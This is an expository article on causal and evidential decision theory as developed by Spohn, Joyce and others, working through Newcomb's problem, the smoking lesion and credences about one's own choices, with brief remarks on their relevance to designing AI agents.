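# Causal and evidential decision theory in the work of Spohn and Joyce, and its bearing on the design of AI agents

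## The basic notions and three standard problems

Decision theory is the study of what an agent has reason to do, given its beliefs and values. Most decision theorists agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about how to calculate it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) considers everything an act would indicate about the world, while causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the act would bring about. In ordinary life the two calculations nearly always favour the same act. They can favour different acts when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the most famous one.

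Wolfgang Spohn, of the University of Konstanz, and James Joyce, of the University of Michigan, both start from causal decision theory (CDT) and have tried to work out how it should treat an agent who has beliefs about its own choice. The question also interests people who think about artificial agents, because a program can interact with copies of itself, and anyone who has its code can run it to find out what it will do.

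### Acts, credences and expected utility

A student wonders whether to study for an exam. Studying and not studying are the acts. Passing and failing are the states, the ways the world might turn out that matter to the student and that the student does not simply choose. An act and a state together fix an outcome, such as passing after a dull week. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the student these utilities:

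| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

A credence is the agent's degree of belief in a proposition, written as a probability between 0 and 1. The student also has conditional credences, which are degrees of belief on a supposition. The credence in a state S conditional on an act A is the credence that both hold, divided by the credence in A:

Cr(S | A) = Cr(S and A) / Cr(A), provided Cr(A) is above zero.

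Suppose the student's credence in passing is 0.9 conditional on studying and 0.2 conditional on not studying. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the outcome is if the agent performs the act:

- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So the student should study.

One act dominates another when it has the better outcome in every state. Dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the acts. In the table, not studying dominates studying, because it is better both if the student is going to pass (5 against 1) and if the student is going to fail (−2 against −8). But this is a bad argument for not studying, because studying makes passing more likely.

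Independence can be probabilistic or causal. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if supposing the act leaves the agent's credence in the state unchanged. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the whole split between the two schools to this ambiguity, with EDT requiring probabilistic independence and CDT requiring causal independence. The states in the student's table are independent of the acts in neither sense, so both schools recommend studying.

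### Evidence without influence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a coin of unknown bias to distinguish the two kinds of independence. Suppose, for example, that the coin has either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of landing heads, and the agent thinks these equally likely. The agent's credence in heads is 0.5 before any toss. After one toss lands heads, the agent's credence that the next will too rises to 0.82. The first toss has no effect on the second, but both depend on the coin's bias.

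The bias is a common cause of the two results, meaning that it influences both and so makes each evidence of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the classic example, in which a drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings on a storm. The falling mercury is strong evidence of the storm but does not cause it.

A causal graph is a drawing of such relations, with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. In the barometer example, arrows run from "air pressure" to "mercury" and to "storm", but no arrow joins "mercury" and "storm". To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. In the graph, an intervention cuts every arrow that points into the variable and leaves the others in place. If somebody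 forces the mercury down by hand, this cuts the arrow from "air pressure" to "mercury", and the low reading is no longer evidence of a storm.

*Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how much difference this can make to a credence. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency one day in five and has no way of noticing it. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days each has probability 0.1. The deficiency is the only link between bananas and migraines. Her probability of a migraine is about 0.65 conditional on eating a banana and about 0.12 conditional on not eating one. If an intervention determines whether she eats the banana, the arrow from the deficiency to the banana disappears, and the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way, the same as its overall frequency (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). To decide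 whether to eat a banana, Cheryl needs to know which of these probabilities to use.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle that Nozick made famous. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a highly reliable predictor forecast the choice. If it predicted one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and if it predicted two-boxing, it left the opaque box empty. The agent knows all this.

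| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Many people find the answer to the problem obvious, but they disagree about what it is. Philosophers are also divided, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one in a 2020 survey, according to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

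One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box got a million dollars, nearly everyone who took both got a thousand, and the agent can choose which group to join. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now will change how much money is in the boxes. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* sharpens this reply by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. Because the agent already knows what the advice would be, the argument doesn't require the friend to exist.

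The chapter gives an analogy that two-boxers can use to explain why they end up poorer. A person chooses between two buttons, "blonde" and "dark". Pressing the one that matches their hair colour pays a million if they are blonde and a thousand if they are dark. People who press "blonde" mostly leave rich, but that gives a dark-haired person no reason to press it. A one-boxer can object that hair colour has nothing to do with how a person reasons about the buttons, whereas the predictor was forecasting how people would reason about the boxes. Much of the later argument depends on whether this difference matters.

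David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, observed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two conceptions of rationality conflict even if the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. Let p be the agent's credence that the prediction is right, whichever act the agent performs, and let utility be proportional to money. If we weight outcomes by credences conditional on the act, one-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000. One-boxing then has the higher expected utility when p exceeds 0.5005.

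### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Two players, out of contact with each other, each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. A lone defector gets 3 and the lone cooperator gets 0. (The wiki Arbital uses the same numbers.) In the table the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
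| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting dominates for each player, since it yields 3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. But if both follow dominance, both defect and get 1 each, and both would prefer the 2 they would get if they both cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0, whereas from mutual cooperation either player can move up from 2 to 3 by defecting. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they seem to have been interested in it because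 they suspected that Nash equilibria are not always the natural solutions of games.

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy, meaning the same deterministic program running on the same inputs in another room. Both players will then make the same choice, so the outcomes in which one gets 3 and the other gets 0 cannot occur. The only possible outcomes are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Still, neither copy can influence the other, and each would get one more by defecting, whatever the other did.

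Lewis argued that this is a version of Newcomb's problem, and the payoffs above have the same structure. Each player in effect decides whether to take 1, and receives a further 2 if and only if the other player declines to take theirs. The 1 corresponds to the visible thousand and the 2 to the million. Because the 2 is only twice the 1, the evidence favours cooperating only when a player's credence that the two will act alike is above 0.75, a higher threshold than in Newcomb's problem. An exact copy easily passes it. Lewis noted that a replica able to predict him could be a pattern of bits in a computer rather than flesh and blood. He would still defect, however alike the players were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes.

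### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem supposes that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a lesion (in some versions, a gene) causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Tobacco companies promoted the genetic version of this idea in the 1950s, and Stern, a philosopher of decision theory, calls his version of the problem "Big Tobacco's Dream".

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns the pleasure of smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, so the agent gets 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both and −10 for cancer alone. The agent's credence in getting cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on abstaining. Smoking leaves the agent better off by 1 whether or not the lesion is there, but it is also strong evidence that the agent will get cancer.

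The structure is the same as in Newcomb's problem, but intuition tends to go the other way. Many people who would turn down the thousand dollars think it absurd to give up a harmless pleasure just to avoid learning bad news about their own bodies. However, if the lesion works by producing a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has the bad news, and smoking gives no further evidence of the lesion. Defenders of EDT have used this point to argue that realistic versions of the case are no problem for their theory. The example of Cheryl's bananas avoids this difficulty by stipulating that she feels no craving.

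Choices of this kind, where an act is evidence about something valuable that it does not cause, are called Newcomb-like problems.

### Policies and learning

So far the question has been which act to choose on a single occasion. A policy is a rule that assigns an act (or a probability for each available act) to every situation the agent might meet. For example, always taking one box when the predictor is reliable is a policy. Reinforcement learning produces policies by training. A program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that acts that led to more reward become more likely. The programmer need not write causal or evidential decision theory into the program.

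The difference between acts and policies matters even to people who would take both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal decision theorist can think it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, because the disposition causes the million to appear, and still think it irrational to one-box when the time comes. The difference is relevant to AI design because someone who builds an agent chooses its dispositions in advance.

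### Spohn, Joyce and the rationalists

According to Academia Europaea's biography, *Wolfgang Spohn*, Spohn wrote his doctoral thesis on the foundations of decision theory in Munich in 1976 and his second thesis, on causality, in 1984. He took up his chair at Konstanz in 1996. In *Professor Dr Wolfgang Spohn*, the Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, counts him among the forerunners of the theory of Bayesian nets, which are graphs like those above with probabilities attached. His later project on decisions, summarized in the University of Konstanz's *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory*, models an agent's possible acts and the moves of chance, and also the decision situations the agent may be in or come to be in, which standard theory leaves out.

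Joyce's best-known book is *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Its main technical result is a representation theorem, which shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, they rank options by expected utility under some assignment of probabilities and utilities. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *James Michael Joyce* credits the theorem with resolving doubts about CDT. The theorem does not by itself decide between causal and evidential decision theory, because it yields either one, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the expected utility formula.

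Spohn and Joyce are academic philosophers who publish in journals and with university presses and argue mainly about what it is rational to do. Several of the theories now discussed in connection with AI came from the "rationalist" community around the web forum LessWrong. Its members include many programmers and AI safety researchers, who often write blog posts and technical reports and tend to ask which decision procedure one would want a machine to have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, and Nate Soares wrote the standard paper on functional decision theory while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The theory tells an agent to choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The two groups read each other and share examples. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), for example, begin with Newcomb's problem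 and the smoking lesion.

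## Evidential and causal expected utility

EDT and CDT both score an act by a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. They differ in the weights.

### The two formulas

Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Divide the possibilities into states so that exactly one state is true, and let u(A, S) be the utility of performing act A in state S. The evidential expected utility of A is

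V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A, S),

where the sum runs over all the states. The student deciding whether to study used this formula. V(A) measures how welcome it would be to learn that one is going to do A, so decision theorists often call it the act's news value.

The evidential formula has two attractions. It doesn't use the notion of causation, which some philosophers think is too obscure to build a theory on. It also gives an act the same expected utility however the agent divides the possibilities into states, provided that an act and a state together determine everything the agent cares about.

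The standard formula for CDT comes from Lewis, who replaced ordinary states with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. The causal expected utility of A is

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A, K).

The agent uses the same credence in K for every act, because nothing it does now can influence which dependency hypothesis is true. Any influence the acts have is already described inside the hypotheses. The student, for example, might have these credences:

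| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | Study | Don't study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Would pass only by studying | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| Would fail either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Studying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6. EDT gave the same values.

### Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor

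Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever act the agent performs, and that utility is proportional to money. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the evidential calculation:

- V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

For CDT there are two dependency hypotheses. Either the million is in the opaque box whatever the agent does, or it is absent whatever the agent does. Let q be the agent's credence that it is there:

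- U(one box) = q × 1,000,000
- U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The causal expected utility of two-boxing is exactly 1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever the value of q. So the agent can see what CDT recommends without knowing how likely the million is or how good the predictor is.

EDT's recommendation does depend on the predictor's accuracy, but 90% is far above the 50.05% threshold for one-boxing derived earlier. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* uses a more general condition, which also covers predictors that are better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. EDT recommends one-boxing if the credence in the million conditional on one-boxing exceeds the credence conditional on two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

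Nearly everyone agrees that EDT recommends one box here and CDT recommends two. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, mention two dissenters. Ellery Eells argued that EDT recommends two-boxing, and Spohn argued that CDT recommends one-boxing.

### Ways to describe dependence

Causal decision theorists have described dependence in several ways. In 1972 Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to Lewis that the agent should use its credences in counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were the case:

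U(A) = Σ Cr(if A were performed, S would hold) × u(A, S).

Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They begin by observing that a person weighing a major decision reasonably asks what would happen if they performed each act. The answer depends on how one reads the counterfactual. In Newcomb's problem, somebody might reason, "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the million would be there." This reasoning backtracks: it revises the past to fit the supposed act. Causal decision theorists instead hold the past fixed, including the contents of the box.

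This version runs into a problem when outcomes depend on chance. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines paying $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both untrue. An agent certain of this gives each a credence of zero, so the formula values the losing bet at zero, the same as declining it.

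Lewis avoided the problem by using counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half". Brian Skyrms preferred not to take counterfactuals as basic. His dependency hypotheses specify the factors outside the agent's influence, and within each one the agent averages over the things it can influence (C), using ordinary conditional credences:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × [Σ Cr(C | K and A) × u(A, C, K)].

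Another version weights outcomes by Cr(S | do(A)), the agent's credence in S given an intervention that sets the act. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made such interventions central to causal modelling. In the example of Cheryl's bananas, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 for both acts on this version, so she should eat one if she likes bananas. EDT would use 0.65 and 0.12, at least if Cheryl had no other evidence about her deficiency.

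These versions usually agree. Gallow proves that the formulas of Stalnaker, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce give equal values under certain assumptions, mainly that there is always a fact about what would happen if the agent performed each act. There is such a fact in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed.

### Joyce's unification

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce held that CDT gave the right answers but was "something of a mess", partly because its results depended on how the agent described the problem. Suppose the agent takes "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as its states, and weights them by its unconditional credences of 0.9 and 0.1. One-boxing then has an expected utility of 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000, so the agent takes one box and may think it has followed CDT. But these states are not causally independent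 of the act, because the prediction is already fixed and the choice determines whether it turns out right. Lewis's formula avoids this mistake by permitting only dependency hypotheses as states, though it requires a very detailed description of the situation.

The other trouble was that EDT had an elegant representation theorem, due to Ethan Bolker, and in Joyce's view CDT had nothing as good.

Joyce's solution was to treat both theories as cases of a single one. The agent should maximize

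V(A ‖ A) = Σ Cr(S ‖ A) × u(A, S),

where Cr(S ‖ A) is its credence in S on the supposition that it performs A. There are two ways to suppose something. To suppose it indicatively is to add it provisionally to what one believes. To suppose it subjunctively is to imagine a situation in which it is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we suppose this indicatively, we keep our knowledge that Hitler never used any, and conclude that something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If we suppose it subjunctively, we conclude that he would probably have used them.

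Indicative supposition turns Joyce's formula into EDT, and subjunctive supposition turns it into CDT. To see how, take an agent that thinks itself equally likely to take one box or both, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Its credences in the four possibilities are:

| | Million there | Million absent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

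To suppose indicatively that it takes one box, the agent discards the bottom row and rescales the top row to add up to 1. Its credence in the million becomes 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. To suppose this subjunctively, the agent moves each probability in the bottom row to the most similar possibility in the top row, the one directly above, where the box has the same contents. Decision theorists call this imaging. The credence in the million is then 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same as before the supposition.

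The figure of 0.5 depends on the agent's credence that it will take one box. If it became certain that it would take both, its credence in the million would fall to 0.1. This shift doesn't change the ranking of the acts in Newcomb's problem, but in some other problems such a shift changes which act looks best.

Joyce then proved a representation theorem for the general theory, so that neither side could claim the better mathematical foundation. He concluded that all value is a kind of news value, though not every kind bears on what to do. The remaining question is which kind of supposition a deliberating agent should use. Joyce considers decision making essentially subjunctive, because evaluating an act means asking what would happen if one did it. An evidentialist will not accept this, so causal decision theorists need an argument that doesn't assume their own formula.

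### The dominance argument for two boxes

The usual argument is about dominance:

1. The million is either in the opaque box or not, and the agent knows that its choice has no influence on which.
2. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000.
3. If the million is absent, taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing.
4. If one act is better than another in every state, and the agent knows that it has no influence over which state is actual, then it is irrational to choose the worse act.
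5. So it is irrational to take only one box.

The first three premises describe the problem, and one-boxers usually accept them. The dispute is about the fourth, the causal dominance principle. An example from Spencer and Wells shows why that principle needs the clause about influence. An extortionist asks a moviegoer for $10 to leave a windshield unbroken. Keeping the $10 is better whether or not the windshield is going to break, but the moviegoer should obviously pay, since paying keeps it from being broken.

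Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think that the principle is false even with this clause. One of their reasons is the case of a firefighter who must enter a burning building by one of three doors. The firefighter calculated the doors' causal expected utilities and remembers that the middle door scored 9 and the other two scored 10 and 0, but not which was which, and has no time to repeat the calculation. The firefighter should take the middle door, although another door has a higher causal expected utility. Spencer and Wells turn cases like this into counterexamples to causal dominance, and argue that an agent should maximize actual value when it is in a position to be guided by actual value. In Newcomb's problem the agent knows that taking both boxes will get it more than taking one would, so their principle still supports two-boxing.

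Two-boxers can also object that EDT treats information oddly. If the agent could look inside the opaque box before choosing, its act would no longer be evidence about the contents, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. But the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. An evidentialist would therefore rather not look, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that such an agent would even pay £500 not to find out. This seems strange when the contents are already settled and the information is true.

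One-boxers can reply that the principle of causal dominance just restates CDT's account of what matters. Some also argue that CDT leads to bad choices in other cases. For instance, *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a bet that CDT recommends although the agent is certain to lose it.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument for one-boxing is about results:

1. The agent wants only money.
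2. People who take one box foreseeably end up with far more money than people who take both.
3. If people want only money, and one way of choosing foreseeably leaves them much poorer than another, then it is irrational to choose that way.
4. So it is irrational to take both boxes.

Imagine a thousand people of each kind, facing a predictor that is right 90% of the time:

| | Million there | Million absent | Average winnings |
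|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-boxers | 900 people get $1,000,000 | 100 people get $0 | $900,000 |
| 1,000 two-boxers | 100 people get $1,001,000 | 900 people get $1,000 | $101,000 |

Defenders of one-boxing compare the averages, which equal the news values calculated with EDT. Defenders of two-boxing compare people who faced the same boxes, and in each column those who took both boxes have $1,000 more. The averages differ so much because the predictor gave full boxes to 900 of the one-boxers and only 100 of the two-boxers.

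Lewis answers the taunt by arguing that the two-boxers with a thousand dollars never had a chance to get a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. He writes that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He adds that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", because the money comes before the choice and the choice doesn't cause it.

Joyce makes a similar point by opening his book with a mock announcement that a "patsy gene" causes both an interest in decision theory and a life of being cheated. The readers who turn to page 3 are exactly those with the gene. Those who stop on page 2 will have better lives, but not because they stopped. A reader who turns the page would have been miserable anyway, and at least gets to enjoy finding the fallacies. By the same reasoning, a two-boxer can envy the one-boxers' circumstances without thinking that they chose well.

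It would help two-boxers if they could show that any theory of rationality can leave those who follow it poorer. Lewis tried to find a predictor that rewards the choice EDT condemns, as Newcomb's predictor rewards the choice CDT condemns. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemns one-boxing, then one-boxing becomes strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same happens if EDT condemns two-boxing. The supposition is therefore contradictory, and no such predictor is possible. An evidentialist may unexpectedly end up poorer for having chosen rationally, but can never expect this when choosing.

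Lewis concluded that the debate was a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently regard the one-boxers' wealth as irrelevant and one-boxers can consistently regard it as proof. *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument from the one-boxers' wealth does not settle whether CDT is adequate. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer comes to think that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they have.

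Some philosophers have looked for a position between the two. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes that we understand causation partly by its role in guiding an agent's conditional credences. If taking one box really remained such good evidence that the million was there, we should say that causation was strange in that case, and take one box. In more realistic cases Price sides with the two-boxers. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes that an agent should evaluate its options by EDT on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its act, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't, then average the results according to how likely it thinks each assumption is. This requires replacing the causal dominance principle with a more restricted one.

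### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Many people who find one-boxing attractive dislike what the same formula implies about the smoking lesion. With the utilities and credences given earlier, the news values are:

- V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

So EDT seems to recommend abstaining, although smoking does no harm. In CDT, the credence q in getting cancer is the same for both acts. Smoking is worth 1 − 10q and abstaining is worth −10q, so smoking is better by 1 whatever q is.

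According to the tickle defence, EDT also recommends smoking, because the agent can notice the craving, as discussed earlier. Once the agent knows whether it has the craving, smoking gives it no further evidence about cancer, so the craving "screens off" the act from the cancer. If the agent notices a craving, its credence in cancer might be 0.8 before it decides and stay at 0.8 whether it smokes or abstains. Smoking is then worth −7 and abstaining −8. If there is no craving and the credence is 0.2, smoking is worth −1 and abstaining −2. EDT favours smoking by 1 in both cases, as CDT does.

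Not every case includes a noticeable craving, so Eells argued that a reflective agent can always rely instead on knowledge of its own beliefs and desires as evidence about the common cause. Philosophers call this a metatickle. As Huttegger reconstructs the argument, Eells assumes that a common cause can lead a rational person to act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. The agent believes this about itself and knows what its beliefs and desires are, so its act gives it no further information about the common cause. If this is right, EDT recommends smoking. It also recommends taking both boxes, because whatever allowed the predictor to forecast the choice must have influenced the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires.

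Eells first defended evidential decision theory by assuming that the two effects of a common cause are independent of each other once the cause is known. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober dropped this assumption and argued that the defence rests instead on weak assumptions about rational deliberation.

Lewis objected to these presuppositions because some agents don't know their own motives or don't choose in accordance with them, and a decision theory should guide them too. Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce its choice, in which case it can still learn something from its choice. Howard Sobel argued that even where the defence makes EDT give the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, EDT and CDT may still disagree when the predictor knows more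 about the agent's decision making than the agent does.

Another question is when the agent acquires this self-knowledge. Jeffrey held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, when they would learn nothing new from the act. Huttegger objects that neither Jeffrey nor Eells explained how deliberation gets an agent to that point, and credits Skyrms with showing that, on their assumptions, deliberation doesn't reliably make the two theories agree. Huttegger changes one of these assumptions and finds that the theories agree much more often. They then conflict only when agents expect not to be fully effective in carrying out their decisions.

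A machine could lack the self-knowledge Eells requires. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a post on a forum for AI alignment research, describes agents that cannot read their own source code. One module holds the agent's beliefs about the world but has no information about the agent's utility function. A separate module combines the beliefs with the utility function to evaluate acts. The agent's choice can therefore still be evidence about its utility function, and so about anything correlated with having that utility function.

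## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own choice

Eells's defence of EDT depends on how well agents know their own motives. Spohn and Joyce disagree about a related question, whether an agent can have a credence about what it will decide while it is still deciding. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. A friend at the table might have a credence of 2/3 that the diner will order red, and the question is whether the diner can have such a credence too while making the choice.

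The earlier example of imaging assumed that an agent can assign probabilities to its own choice, because the agent's credence that the opaque box held the million depended on its credence that it would take only that box.

### Spohn's principle

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, proposed that a decision model must not contain any subjective probabilities for acts, explicitly or implicitly. He exempts trivial cases, such as the probability of an act conditional on itself. For Spohn, an act is anything the model represents as under the agent's complete control. Walking across town counts as an act if the model leaves out possible obstacles. If the model represents each step separately, the whole walk is no longer an act and may have a probability.

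One of his arguments is that these probabilities have no use:

1. To choose, an agent needs to know how much it values the possible results of each act, and how likely each result is if it performs the act.
2. The probability of the act itself is not part of this information.
3. A decision model should contain only those beliefs and desires that make a difference to the agent's choices and preferences.
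4. So a decision model should not contain probabilities for acts.

The second premise looks right, since neither V(A) nor U(A) multiplies anything by the agent's credence in A. But a credence in an act can be implicit in other credences. If a state S is more likely given A than given not-A, then

Cr(A) = [Cr(S) − Cr(S | not A)] / [Cr(S | A) − Cr(S | not A)].

The student's credence in passing is 0.9 conditional on studying and 0.2 conditional on not studying. If the student's overall credence in passing is 0.55, the formula gives a credence of (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5 in studying. Spohn accepts that a model without probabilities for acts must also lack unconditional probabilities for anything that depends probabilistically on those acts. In such a model, the student has no overall credence in passing while deliberating. In Newcomb's problem, the agent either has no overall credence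 in the million or treats the million as probabilistically independent of its choice.

Spohn concluded that Jeffrey's version of EDT was unacceptable because it treats acts like any other propositions and gives them all probabilities. A more cautious version could avoid this objection. Rabinowicz points out in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that the evidential formula needs only credences conditional on acts, and we could treat these conditional credences as basic instead of defining them in terms of credences in the acts.

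People do say things like "I probably won't wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn interprets this as a prediction about circumstances, in which the speaker doubts that there will be a heatwave or a large cash offer for wearing shorts. He thinks the remark is out of place once the speaker has to decide whether to put on the shorts.

### Betting on one's own act

Spohn's other argument relies on the traditional way of measuring credences. If 70 cents is a fair price to an agent for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, the agent's credence in rain is 0.7. The ratio of the fair price to the prize is the agent's betting rate. The argument then goes:

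1. If an agent has a credence in a proposition, it has a betting rate for it.
2. An agent can win a bet on its own act by performing the act.
3. So it will accept the bet if the net gain is large enough to make the act its best option, and otherwise refuse, whatever the ratio of price to prize.
4. So it has no betting rate for the act, and therefore no credence in it.

Rabinowicz gives an example in which an agent should take one bet on its own act and refuse another, even though the price of each is two thirds of the prize. Suppose that act B is worth 4 more to the agent than act A. If a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, the net gain is 5, so the agent does best to take the bet and perform A. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, so the agent should refuse it and perform B.

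He objects that betting on an act differs from deciding to perform it. An agent that wasn't sure it would follow through might refuse even the first bet. To rule this out, we would have to assume that the agent is certain of its own rationality. But then an agent that could work out which act was rational would be certain of its choice before making it, and many who think that deliberation limits prediction deny that this is possible.

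The argument could rest on the weaker claim that the offer of a bet changes the probability of the act. Rabinowicz replies that an offer can also change the probability of something the agent will do next year, so the argument would also rule out credences about future acts, which most people think we can have. An agent that forgot each bet as soon as it had made it would gain no new motive from the bet. This would allow for credences about future acts, but an agent that chooses the bet and the act at the same moment has no time to forget.

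In his 2002 reply to Levi, Joyce wrote that the failure of the usual wagers on one's own acts shows only that credences in acts are "difficult to measure". On this view, offering an agent a bet on its own act can change its credence in that act, but the agent still had a credence beforehand, just as a small sample of liquid had a temperature before the thermometer warmed it.

Someone who thinks a credence is nothing more than a disposition to bet can't give this answer. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace that idea to Frank Ramsey, who defined degrees of belief by an agent's choices among gambles. In Ramsey's system, a side bet on an act adds a reward to the act, so the choice doesn't reveal how likely the agent thought the act was. The betting argument is therefore good if we adopt Ramsey's definition, but weak if betting is only one way to reveal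 a credence.

### Levi's argument from idle principles

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, summed up his view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In its weak form, the thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as something it might really do. The strong form is that the agent should assign its options no probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, derives the strong form from the weak one with the help of another bet:

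1. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, and that someone offers it a bet that pays 10 if it does A.
2. At any price up to 10, taking the bet and doing A is at least as good as anything else the agent can do. So its betting rate for A is 1.
3. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will do A.
4. By the weak thesis, B is then not really one of its options.
5. The same reasoning removes every option except the best, so principles of rational choice never have anything to rule out.
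6. These principles should sometimes rule something out. So a deliberating agent should not have credences in its options.

Levi thinks an agent's credences about its own choice would be useless for deliberation, because the agent could not use them to calculate expected utilities. He doesn't say that they are incoherent, and an agent could have them.

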